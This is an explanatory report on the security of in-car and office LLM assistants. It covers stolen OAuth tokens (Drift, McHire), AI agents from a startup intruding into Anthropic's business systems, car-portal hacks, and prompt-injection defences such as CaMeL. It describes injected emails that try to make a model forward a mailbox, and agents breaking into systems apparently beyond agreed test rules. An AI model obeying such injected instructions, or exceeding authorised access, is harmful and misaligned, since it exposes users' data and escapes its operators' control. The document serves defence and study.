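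The token's scope is the set of permissions the driver approved. One token might only let its holder read the calendar, while another also lets them read, send and delete mail. The token's lifetime is how long the provider accepts it, often about an hour. The provider usually also issues a refresh token so that the driver doesn't have to sign in again on every trip. The server can exchange this for new access tokens over weeks or months, or until someone revokes it.

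The provider checks that the token sent with each request is genuine, is still valid and has a scope that covers the operation. It normally doesn't check who sent the request. Engineers call this a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it. This lets the assistant fetch mail while the user is driving and can't type a code, but it also lets anyone who copies the token use it as the assistant would.

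### What a thief can do with the driver's token

Suppose a thief breaks into the carmaker's server and copies the token for the driver's mailbox. The thief's program sends a search request to the mail provider with the token attached, and the provider returns the messages. This request bypasses the model, which handled the driver's question about Anna, so the guardrails have no text to check. The assistant's conversation logs would contain no sign of the theft, although the provider's logs might include requests from an unfamiliar address.

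Two-factor authentication doesn't stop this thief, because the driver already gave the second proof of identity when connecting the account.

Someone who steals the token an assistant uses to access email can do things the assistant would refuse to do. A carmaker's system prompt might tell the assistant to ask before sending an email and never to delete one, but these rules apply only to the model. If the token's scope includes sending and deleting, the thief can do both without asking anyone.

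| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What the guardrails receive |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's mail password | Use the whole account, unless the provider demands a second proof of identity | Nothing |
| The assistant's token for the mailbox | Anything within its scope, until it expires or someone revokes it | Nothing |
| The driver's sign-in to the assistant | Anything the assistant would do for the driver | Requests that look like the driver's |

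A carmaker's server would probably hold such tokens for many drivers. An attacker who broke into the server could steal them all at once, while one who relies on prompt injection has to get an email to each assistant and hope the model obeys it.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, a thief used tokens belonging to the AI chat agent Drift to take data from many companies. Drift talks to visitors on companies' websites, and many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, a service in which companies keep records of their contacts, sales and support cases. Drift's owner, Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, held the tokens for these connections.

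The theft began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, where programmers store code. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to that account, downloaded material from it and added a guest user, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March and found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for more secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

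Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thief then searched the exported support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main purpose was to collect credentials. Such records can easily contain credentials, for instance when a customer pastes a password into a support request, so one stolen token can lead to others. The thief deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived, so companies could still check for signs of the theft.

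Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. They had to revoke both kinds because a refresh token can be used to get new access tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace for add-on software.

Salesloft at first wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the theft did not affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a connection to customers' mailboxes, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the connection and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. It replaced the keys it managed centrally,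 which invalidated the affected tokens, but customers who had connected other services with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

The number of organisations that lost data is less certain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 that might be affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Some of the 700 may have lost no data, and the count of 22 excludes any victim that did not confirm it.

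One of the victims was Palo Alto Networks, which had tested cloud platforms' content filters earlier that year. Its notice, *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), describes the data involved as mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic support cases. Elastic, another software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one mail account. The scope of the tokens limited the email exposure. Google said the thief could reach only mailboxes specifically connected to Drift.

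A more accurate guardrail would not have prevented any of this, because the thief's requests went straight to Salesforce and Google. The thief could have exported the same data even if Drift had never revealed a record to a website visitor. The chat agent contributed to the theft because it needed access to customer records, so somebody had to store the tokens. An ordinary scheduling tool with the same connections would have been just as useful to the thief. Still, the case confirms, in one large instance, Karimi and Kaleck's claim that attackers use stolen credentials to get around an assistant.

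### The administrator account behind a hiring assistant

Paradox.ai makes hiring chatbots. Its assistant Olivia interviews applicants on McHire, a recruitment site that about 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site for a few hours and described their findings in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh.

They first tried a prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the assistant could give only prepared replies. They then found a sign-in page for Paradox.ai staff that accepted "123456" as both username and password. Logging in made them administrators of a restaurant that existed only for testing.

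The test restaurant had no real applicants, but the site's software had a second flaw. When a signed-in user requested an applicant's record by its number, the software returned it without checking whether that user was allowed to see it. The records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and the progress of the application. They also contained a token that someone could use to sign in as the applicant and read the chat.

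The weak password was an authentication failure. The missing check, an authorization failure, was probably more serious, because anyone with a restaurant's account could have exploited it. A strong password on the test account would only have made the flaw harder for outsiders to find.

Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. But according to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), most of the chat records were not linked to an applicant and held no personal information. The company also said that the researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal information, and that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. The two versions are compatible if 64 million is the number of records rather than people, which seems likely because the record of the researchers'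 own test application was numbered just above 64 million. The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had fixed the remaining issues.

The company regarded this as an isolated oversight. Krebs on Security (2025) then found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the personal device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam at about the same time. Many were weak or reused, and one seven-digit password had at some point given access to the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The malware also copied browser cookies that keep a user signed in. Like an access token, such a cookie can work for anyone who has it, sometimes without a password or second proof of identity. The cookie for the company's central sign-in system was set to expire in December 2025, about half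 a year later.

Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords were still valid and that its central sign-in had required a second proof of identity since 2020. A service can also reject a cookie before its expiry date, so an unexpired cookie may no longer work. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used these credentials to reach applicants' data, so they are evidence of weak protection but do not show that a second breach occurred.

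Olivia withstood the attempted injection, although two people trying for part of an afternoon is a weak test. The applicants' data was still exposed. No filter on Olivia's conversations could have prevented that, because the administrators' website read the records from the company's systems without involving the assistant. Administrators need this access to do their work, but a security review that concentrates on the chatbot can easily overlook it. Paradox.ai admitted that its own penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had missed the software flaw.

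### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Drift and McHire both exposed data that customers had entrusted to a product with an assistant in it. In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into the internal systems of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, which was unrelated to Claude. Cathedral, which four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, said that its agents needed less than 12 hours.

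Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access, but the two companies disagree about much else. The table combines their statements from Chowdhary's article, Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), and Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026).

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
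|---|---|---|
| Data reached | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some about advanced models | A limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, with some customers' contact and account details |
| Effort | Under 12 hours | Days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software beforehand |
| Discovery | Cathedral reported its findings | Monitoring had already flagged some of the activity, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
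| Conduct | Access kept to the minimum, in line with research practice | Cathedral broke the rules for outside testers and did not disclose all its testing |

Anthropic says the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights (the parameters needed to run a copy of Claude) or customers' conversations with Claude. It has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, and it accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what they mean for national security.

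Both sides have an interest in their version. Cathedral sells security and investors value it at $1.4 billion, so a famous victim is good advertising. Anthropic would like the incident to look small. Both may be right about the effort involved if Cathedral began timing only when the agents turned to the other companies' software. Cathedral's report was still a draft in late October, and neither side had named the vendors or the flaws.

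If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, Cathedral did what Karimi and Kaleck expect of attackers and moved on to a weaker link after failing to breach its main target. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. His remark would apply equally to Drift's customers.

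The incident otherwise differs from the Drift case. The published accounts mention vulnerabilities in business software, and none reports that Cathedral stole an assistant's tokens or got in through a product that Anthropic sells. A company outside the AI industry with the same software might have lost the same kinds of data. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about the safety of using Claude, and better guardrails on Claude would not have affected it.

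Guardrails on the AI model behind the attacking agents could in principle have made it refuse to break into a company. But companies invite outsiders to test their systems, and Anthropic has a programme for such tests. A request to break in can look the same whether or not the target has agreed to it.

### Stolen access to the models

A carmaker that rents a model through a cloud service receives a key, which its orchestrator sends with every request. The cloud service uses the key to identify whom to bill. Like an access token, an ordinary key works for anyone who copies it. A thief can use the model at the carmaker's expense, or make a profit by selling access for less than the official price.

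The bill for stolen access can be large. Wu and colleagues' in-car assistant, which won the July competition, cost an estimated $0.27 per simulated conversation. If a thief resold access and the buyers held 100,000 such conversations, the carmaker would owe $27,000.

A thief with a stolen model key can bypass some of the guardrails, but cannot open the driver's mailbox, which requires a different credential. The thief writes the whole input, including the system prompt, so the model does not receive the carmaker's rules. The thief's requests also bypass the filters on the carmaker's own server. The model's safety training still applies, as do any filters that the cloud service runs on all requests made with that key. These remaining guardrails cannot distinguish a thief from a paying customer, but they can block requests from either for help making a weapon. More accurate guardrails would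 therefore not prevent the theft, but they could reduce the harm people do with the stolen access.

Some models are valuable to intruders because few people may use them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems first. Later that month, it was investigating a report that outsiders had used the model through a supplier's systems. According to a statement quoted by News Anarchist (2026), Anthropic had no evidence that they had gone beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. News Anarchist described the use as harmless so far, such as building simple websites. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) thought the outsiders had needed only a contractor and a correct guess at a web address. This was the expert's reading of the reports, not a finding of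 Anthropic's investigation.

If the reports are accurate, access control failed and people used the model without authorisation. The incident involved no assistant's tokens and put no customer's mail or files at risk. Anthropic named 12 launch partners and included more than 40 other organisations in the programme. Each organisation, and each contractor it employed, added accounts through which someone might reach the model.

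For a carmaker, the more likely problem is that strangers use its key for something the cloud service forbids. The service would attribute those requests to the carmaker and might suspend the key. The assistant would then lose its cloud model in every car that uses the key.

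## Vehicle software and the carmaker's online services

A programming mistake can let an attacker into a system without a stolen password or token. Karimi and Kaleck name the vehicle's software as another weak link. In a connected car, the relevant software ranges from small computers behind the dashboard to the websites that dealers use. Much of it can unlock the doors or report the car's location without involving an assistant.

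### How a command reaches the car

Suppose a driver taps a button in the carmaker's phone app to warm the car before leaving the house. The app sends the request to the carmaker's cloud, the servers that store customers' accounts and communicate with their cars. A server checks that the account has rights to this car, then sends the command over the mobile network to the car's telematics unit, which is in effect a built-in mobile phone.

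The command reaches the heater over the car's internal networks, which connect its electronic control units. These are small computers that each run one or a few functions, such as the windows or the brakes. The networks are often of a type called CAN (controller area network), and basic CAN gives a control unit no way to verify where a message came from. Carmakers therefore usually divide the units among several networks and join them through a gateway, a unit that passes on only the messages its rules allow. For example, a gateway might let the head unit set the temperature but block any message from it to the brakes.

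A spoken request for heat starts at the head unit, which combines multimedia with partial control over certain vehicle functions, according to Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car*. A head unit can come with the car or be added later, and it often has its own SIM card slot. Once the model has written the tool call, the command travels over the car's internal networks to the heater.

A work assistant depends on still more systems. Automotive World's *Cerence AI debuts xUI, its hybrid, LLM-based platform* describes software that runs partly in the car and partly in the cloud and keeps working without a connection. Cerence's Mobile Work Agent runs on this platform and gives drivers voice access to Microsoft's Copilot, Teams, Outlook and OneNote, according to Computer Weekly. Karimi and Kaleck trace the agent's requests from the infotainment system through checks on the user and the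 device to cloud services, and then to the model.

Their account leaves out the portals, which are websites where the carmaker's staff and dealers look up customers, sell cars and manage access to them. The assistant doesn't need a portal to answer the driver, but a portal may give access to the same customer accounts and send the same remote commands as the phone app.

| Part | What it does | What an in-car assistant needs it for |
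|---|---|---|
| Head unit | Runs media, navigation and apps | Recording speech and running some or all of the assistant |
| Cellular link | Connects the car to the internet | Reaching a cloud model, mail and calendar |
| Internal networks and gateway | Carry commands to the control units | Carrying out tool calls such as opening a window |
| Carmaker's cloud | Stores accounts and relays remote commands | Often running the orchestrator and storing access tokens |
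| Phone app | Lets the owner lock, locate or start the car | At most, setting up the assistant |
| Staff and dealer portals | Let employees look up customers and cars | Nothing |

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and criminals broke into several of these parts. The four cases below are evidence that the systems beneath an LLM assistant can be breached. None of the attacks went through an assistant, and nobody reported reaching one through the breached systems.

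### The websites behind the car

Sam Curry, one of the two researchers who examined the McHire recruitment site, had bought his mother a 2023 Subaru on the condition that he could try to hack it. In November 2024 he started with Subaru's phone app and found nothing wrong with it. The app's servers reliably refused commands from people without rights to a car. Curry recounts in *Hacking Subaru* that he and Shubham Shah then looked for websites meant for employees and found the administration portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. A flaw in the portal let them take over an employee's account, and they got past the portal's second identity check.

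The account gave them access to practically every Subaru with the service in the United States, Canada and Japan. To find a car, they needed only its licence plate or a few details about the owner, such as a surname and postcode. They could then start or stop it remotely, lock or unlock it, and see where it was. The portal also showed the owner's address, emergency contacts, the last digits of a payment card and the car's PIN.

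It stored at least a year of each car's locations, accurate to within five metres and updated whenever the engine started. Curry exported about 1,600 positions for his mother's car.

With a friend's permission, the two researchers added themselves as authorised users of her car and unlocked it. She received no message about either step. They reported the flaw just before midnight on 20 November, and Subaru had fixed it by four o'clock the next afternoon. Curry published his account in January 2025.

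Curry states that nobody exploited the flaw maliciously. Torque News reported that Subaru's spokesman also said nobody had accessed customer information without authorisation. Neither explained how they had ruled out misuse. An intruder using an employee's account can be hard to spot in the records, because looking up customers is part of the employee's job.

The repair closed the flaw but left staff with broad access. Curry's example is an 18-year-old employee in Texas who can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm. According to TechSpot, a Subaru spokesperson confirmed that certain employees can access location data and said that they receive training and sign confidentiality agreements. These measures may deter a curious employee, but they don't limit what a stranger can do after taking over an employee's account.

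A second portal had much the same weakness. *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (Zveare, 2025) describes a system that an unnamed carmaker provides to its American dealers. New users were supposed to need an invitation, but the portal didn't verify it or check whether they were entitled to the powers their account would have. Zveare could therefore make himself a national administrator, with access to the sales, finances, customer records and car orders of more than 1,000 dealerships.

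Zveare could also take control of customers' cars. In a test with a friend's car, he transferred the ownership record to his own account, then used the carmaker's ordinary phone app to track the car, unlock it and start the engine. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker’s Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* adds that an attacker would have needed only the victim's name. Zveare believes the method would have worked on any of the brand's models since 2012 with a standard telematics module, but he demonstrated it on only one car.

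He reported the flaws on 3 February 2025, and the carmaker fixed them within a week, according to CyberInsider. He presented them at the DEF CON security conference in August. The carmaker investigated and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them earlier, according to Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control*.

The software in the cars appears to have worked as intended in both cases. The doors opened because the carmaker's own servers sent a valid command, and the servers sent it because an account with the necessary rights had requested it. Karimi and Kaleck's phrase "compromising the vehicle's software" is therefore too narrow for what happened. Authentication and authorization failed on websites, as they did at McHire. A content filter would have had no text to check, and a rule in the car against unlocking the doors at speed would have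 allowed the command, since unlocking a parked car is normal.

### Seventy-six flaws in three days

Specialists can also easily find flaws in the devices themselves. Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in Japan that pays researchers to break into cars' electronics and charging equipment. In January 2026, the organisers awarded $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

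Few of these flaws were in software that a carmaker installs. Childs attributes two of the first day's 37 flaws to Tesla's infotainment system. Childs also reports that a contestant used three flaws on the second day against Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system on which carmakers can build their own infotainment software. The organisers did not publish a breakdown of the total, but all the other successful entries targeted chargers or aftermarket head units. The remaining 71 of the 76 flaws, or 93%, were therefore in eight products: five chargers and three head units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony.

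| Target | Previously unknown flaws |
|---|---|
| Chargers and aftermarket head units | 71 |
| Automotive Grade Linux | 3 |
| Tesla infotainment | 2 |

Several teams gained root access to a head unit, which means full control of its operating system. The Tesla attack worked through a USB connection, so an attacker would need physical access to the car. One team showed it controlled a fast charger by installing the video game *Doom* on it. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the largest single prize, $60,000, went to an attack on the same charger model through the plug that goes into the car.

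The count excludes "collisions", in which a contestant used a flaw that another had already demonstrated. Collisions were common, which suggests that some of these flaws are not hard for a specialist to find. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how many ways into a product exist, since a team often needed two or three flaws for one attack.

Only eight of more than 70 attempts failed. Contestants choose their targets, prepare in advance and enter when they have something that works, so their success rate is not that of an ordinary attacker. The results also don't show that factory-installed head units are safer than aftermarket ones, because many contestants probably chose car radios and home chargers for the ease of buying one and taking it apart on a desk. Childs published the results day by day, before the manufacturers could have repaired anything, so they don't show how quickly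 the flaws disappeared.

### Malware through the updater

The researchers in the contest had permission, but in June 2026 the security software company Kaspersky found criminals' software on head units that people were using in their cars. Kaspersky published the discovery in August and described the software as the first documented malware to infect head units by a method specific to such devices.

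The units ran firmware (a device's built-in software) from DoFun, a Chinese company that supplies the makers of aftermarket head units, according to Help Net Security's *Android car head units infected with proxy botnet malware*. A legitimate program on each unit collected usage data and installed updates on instructions from the manufacturer's server. It could also install new apps. The attackers used this channel to deliver a small program that fetched others in stages. The small program had no icon or window, so the owner had little chance of noticing it.

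In its final form, the malware contacted the attackers every 90 minutes by default. It sent them the unit's model, screen resolution and network hardware address, and the name of the connected Wi-Fi network. Kaspersky saw the attackers use two of the malware's nine commands. The attackers could make the head unit load advertisements to earn money fraudulently. They also turned it into a relay in a proxy network, which passes strangers' internet traffic through the owner's connection so that it appears to come from the car. Some companies sell access to such connections.

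None of the nine commands controls the car. Kaspersky writes that a head unit typically holds nothing of value to an attacker, which would explain why these attackers wanted its internet connection. Researchers at Nokia found the same relay program on television boxes at about the same time, so the attackers don't seem to have targeted cars in particular. Kaspersky attributes the campaign with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which it links to Badbox, a large network of hijacked Android devices.

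The number of infected cars is unknown. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* cites DoFun's claim to serve more than 30 million vehicle owners, but that figure covers the company's whole market. The campaign had probably been running for some time, because the addresses from which head units downloaded the first program contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026. According to Kaspersky (2026), DoFun has said that it fixed the problem after Kaspersky's warning. Blocking the channel prevents new infections but does not by itself remove the malware from head units that already have it.

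Like Tymshare's compiler, the updater acted as a confused deputy. Kaspersky does not explain how the attackers were able to send instructions through the manufacturer's channel, so the exact fault is unclear. An updater needs the authority to install software, and a carmaker can't simply remove that authority, because it also uses updates to fix security flaws.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

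Many countries let carmakers sell a new model only after an authority has approved it, a procedure called type approval. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval. UNECE drafts vehicle rules that its members and other countries can adopt. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not use type approval, so the regulation would not have governed the dealer portal there.

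A carmaker has to pass two examinations. In the first, the authority checks its cyber security management system, meaning the procedures by which the company finds risks, deals with them and responds to attacks. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. In the second, the authority examines the vehicle type:

1. The carmaker identifies the critical parts of the vehicle and assesses the risks to them, including risks from suppliers and from external systems that the car communicates with.
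2. It protects the vehicle against the risks it has found and tests whether the protection works.
3. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, with a focus on the highest risks.

The duties continue after the sale. The carmaker must monitor its vehicles for attacks and new weaknesses, and report to the authority at least once a year. These procedures must cover a vehicle type until the last car of that type is off the road. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate, and the company can then lose approval for its vehicles.

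An annex to the regulation lists threats that every carmaker has to consider, and many of them closely match the four cases. The first entry covers attackers who use the carmaker's servers to attack a vehicle or extract data, such as staff who abuse their privileges and outsiders who get in over the internet. Other entries describe compromised software updates and attacks through a USB port. Although the regulation lists these threats, a programmer can still fail to check an invitation to a portal, and an authority that tests a sample of measures can miss the one that fails.

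The regulation also approves vehicle types, not the products an owner connects to a car, such as a charger or a head unit installed years after purchase. The carmaker has to consider the risks these products pose to the vehicle, but the approval does not certify the products. The contest's 71 flaws in chargers and aftermarket units and the DoFun malware therefore all concerned equipment outside the approved vehicle.

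UN Regulation 156, which deals specifically with software updates, requires procedures that reasonably protect updates from manipulation before and during delivery (Vellinga and Mulder, 2025, *Under Attack*). A carmaker would have to apply these procedures to the updater on a factory-installed head unit.

### How far the rules reach an assistant

Regulation 155 predates the spread of LLM assistants, and its list of threats does not include prompt injection. The list does cover entertainment apps and other third-party software in the car, and carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk". If a stranger's email could make the assistant open the windows, the carmaker would have to assess that as a risk to a function of the vehicle.

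The regulation applies less clearly to the driver's correspondence. Its list of threats includes unauthorised access to the owner's private information, such as an address book or location data, which would plausibly cover messages stored on the head unit. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of road vehicles and their functions, and the mailbox itself is on the mail provider's servers.

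The model is usually a supplier's product running on another company's computers. The regulation requires the carmaker to show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers, but puts no duty on the model's supplier. The carmaker can meet this requirement through contracts, tests and limits on what the model may control. The regulation sets no maximum for how often an assistant may misjudge a voice command or follow instructions in an email.

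Cloud models raise a further difficulty because they can change while the car stays the same. A carmaker must notify the authority of any modification of the vehicle type that affects its technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. A new version of a cloud model might make the assistant easier or harder to mislead, but it is unclear from the text whether the carmaker would have to report this as a modification of the vehicle.

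To meet the regulation, carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that BMW's researchers applied to assistants. It sets engineering requirements for managing cybersecurity risks to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. According to its summary, it does not prescribe specific technology (ISO/SAE, 2021). For example, a carmaker would have to analyse the risks of a voice assistant on the head unit, but the standard would not specify which filter to buy.

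According to the engineering firm NewTec, the standard covers a vehicle's components and interfaces, including replacement parts and accessories, but not external systems. It therefore covers the head unit and its connection to the cloud, but not the cloud service itself. Compliance is voluntary, but Vellinga and Mulder point out that it can still matter, because an approval authority may reject a vehicle it considers unsafe even if the vehicle meets every mandatory requirement.

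### The Cyber Resilience Act and cars

Karimi and Kaleck also mention the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. They present it as one of the rules raising security standards for connected cars, and write that it and the UN rules require round-the-clock monitoring and software updates.

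The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products covered by Regulation 2019/2144, the EU law on the type approval of vehicles and their systems and components (Better Regulation, *Article 2 Scope*, 2024). According to the Act's preamble, this is because vehicle law already imposes cybersecurity requirements, in particular through UN Regulation 155. The exclusion also covers a head unit that is part of a type-approved car.

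Vellinga and Mulder, two legal scholars in the Netherlands, question whether vehicle law offers equal protection, and ask whether a smartphone could end up more secure than a car. The Act requires a phone manufacturer to deliver its product without known exploitable weaknesses and to provide security updates, usually for at least five years. The manufacturer must also promptly report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Regulation 155 sets fewer specific requirements for the product and concentrates on the carmaker's procedures, but its duties last as long as any car of the type is in use, which is often much longer than five years.

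The Act still matters for some products used with cars. Vellinga and Mulder conclude that phones, their operating systems and their apps all have to comply. An assistant that runs on the driver's phone and only appears on the car's screen, as with Android Auto, would thus come under different rules from one built into the head unit, even if both read the same email aloud. The Act probably also covers a carmaker's phone app and any of the carmaker's services that the app needs to function. Chargers and aftermarket head units may fall under it too, if vehicle type approval does not cover them. This may be why the law firm Osborne Clarke lists the Act among the rules that companies in the connected-vehicle supply chain need to consider.

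The Act does not cover a model that the carmaker rents from a cloud company, because it excludes cloud services that someone other than the product's manufacturer designed and developed on their own responsibility. For these services, its preamble refers to NIS2, an EU directive that requires medium-sized and large cloud providers, among others, to manage the risks to their networks and systems.

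| Rule | Factory-installed head unit | Carmaker's cloud | Rented cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Covered as part of the vehicle | Covered where it creates risks for the vehicle | The carmaker must manage the supplier's risks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (voluntary) | Covered | Only the car's interface to it | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Excluded | Probably covered where the phone app needs it | Excluded if developed outside the carmaker's responsibility |
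| NIS2 | Not a product rule | Depends on the company and the service | Covers medium-sized and large cloud providers |

NIS2 is about the security of the provider's own organisation. A provider could protect its servers well enough to satisfy the directive and still supply a model that forwards the driver's mail when a stranger's email contains an instruction to do so.

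## Access limits and fixed rules enforced outside the model

A misled model can write a tool call to forward the driver's mail, but the mail isn't sent until other software carries out the call. A carmaker can withhold permission to forward mail or block the call with ordinary code. Neither measure depends on the model recognising an attack, but people can still make mistakes when they choose the permissions and write the rules.

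### Three principles for limiting access

Three principles of security engineering are much older than language models. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access required for its task. Complete mediation means checking every access, including repeated ones. Refusal by default means that software denies a request unless a rule allows it, so a missing rule may block a legitimate request but won't expose data.

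To learn whether Anna is late and move the meeting, the assistant needs permission to read mail and edit the calendar, but not to send or delete mail. If its access token doesn't allow sending or deleting, the mail provider rejects any attempt to forward the mailbox, whether by a misled model or by a thief who has copied the token. The thief can still read all the mail. The carmaker can also limit the tools it gives the model. A tool that can change only a meeting's time, not its description or guest list, leaves little room for leaking text through the notice sent to participants.

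Permissions can also be limited in time. Short-lived access tokens help against theft only if the carmaker protects refresh tokens better than the access tokens they renew.

Office assistants often start with far too much access. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' warnings that the permissions Microsoft 365 Copilot inherits from its users are often too broad. Even if a company corrected every permission, an assistant with all of its user's access would still have more than it needs for any one task. An employee may use a thousand files in a year, but a question about one project concerns perhaps five of them.

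A company can also limit which text reaches the model. In August 2026, Microsoft was previewing a setting that excludes emails from outside the company from the material Copilot draws on (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). This stops those emails from misleading Copilot, but it also stops Copilot from finding legitimate messages from customers. The setting is off by default, so it protects only companies that turn it on.

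Under complete mediation, a server checks every request the assistant makes, even if it has just approved a similar one. If a colleague stops sharing her calendar with the driver at noon, a request at five past noon should fail. Many companies also mark documents and emails with labels such as "Confidential", and the server can check the label against a rule before it releases the text. The rule can be stricter for the assistant than for its user. For example, a driver might be allowed to open a confidential contract at a desk, but the server would never send it to the car's assistant, which would read it aloud.

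A label does nothing unless a data loss prevention (DLP) rule acts on it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" when no rule for Copilot checks for that label. Even a working rule can reveal that confidential information exists. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. If such an email concerned a planned takeover or layoffs, its existence may be more sensitive than anything else in it.

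Refusal by default is hardest to apply in a car, because cars lose their connection. An assistant that runs on the head unit may have stored yesterday's emails, but offline it can't check whether the company has since withdrawn the driver's access or relabelled a message. Refusing would stop the driver from hearing mail in a long tunnel, while relying on the last known permissions could let a dismissed employee keep listening for as long as the car stays offline. A compromise is to let each stored permission expire after, for example, 15 minutes, so that the driver can still hear mail during a short disconnection and a dismissed employee can't keep listening indefinitely.

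The heating needs no such check and should keep working. Refusal can itself endanger the driver, for example if the defroster won't start in fog or the doors stay locked after a crash. The engineers therefore have to decide for each function what the car should do when it cannot check a rule, and a few functions should go ahead anyway.

### CaMeL, a plan that an email cannot change

These principles limit which tools an assistant can use, but a misled model can still use any tool that the driver needs. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system from Google DeepMind, restricts how the model may use its tools within a single request. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with examples from email. CaMeL would handle the driver's request about the heat and Anna's message roughly as follows.

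1. A privileged model reads the driver's words and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It turns up the heat, fetches Anna's latest email and stores it where the privileged model can't read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and answers one question from the plan in a prescribed format.
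4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who may read it. Any value that the program derives from the answer inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and the labels on its data and returns "allow" or "deny".

The program might look like this:

```
set_temperature(23)
email = latest_email(sender="Anna")
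delay = ask_quarantined_model("How many minutes late?", email, number)
if delay > 0:
    move_meeting("Anna", delay)
```

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, that instruction may well affect the quarantined model's output, but the model can return only a number. The program has no line that sends mail, and the privileged model, which could have written one, never receives the email.

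Anna's email still determines whether the meeting moves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering: outside data can select among the paths in the plan but cannot add a new one. The driver authorised exactly that influence in this request. A false number could still move the meeting to three in the morning, unless a policy restricts meetings to working hours.

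The labels matter when outside text supplies a detail of a planned action. The CaMeL paper identified this gap in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. In one of Willison's examples, a user wants to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The plan properly includes a call that sends mail, but whoever wrote the last email can influence which address the quarantined model returns. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from an email, which is the kind of information the compiler at Tymshare lacked. The policy can then allow the call only for recipients the user already trusts, and otherwise require the user's confirmation.

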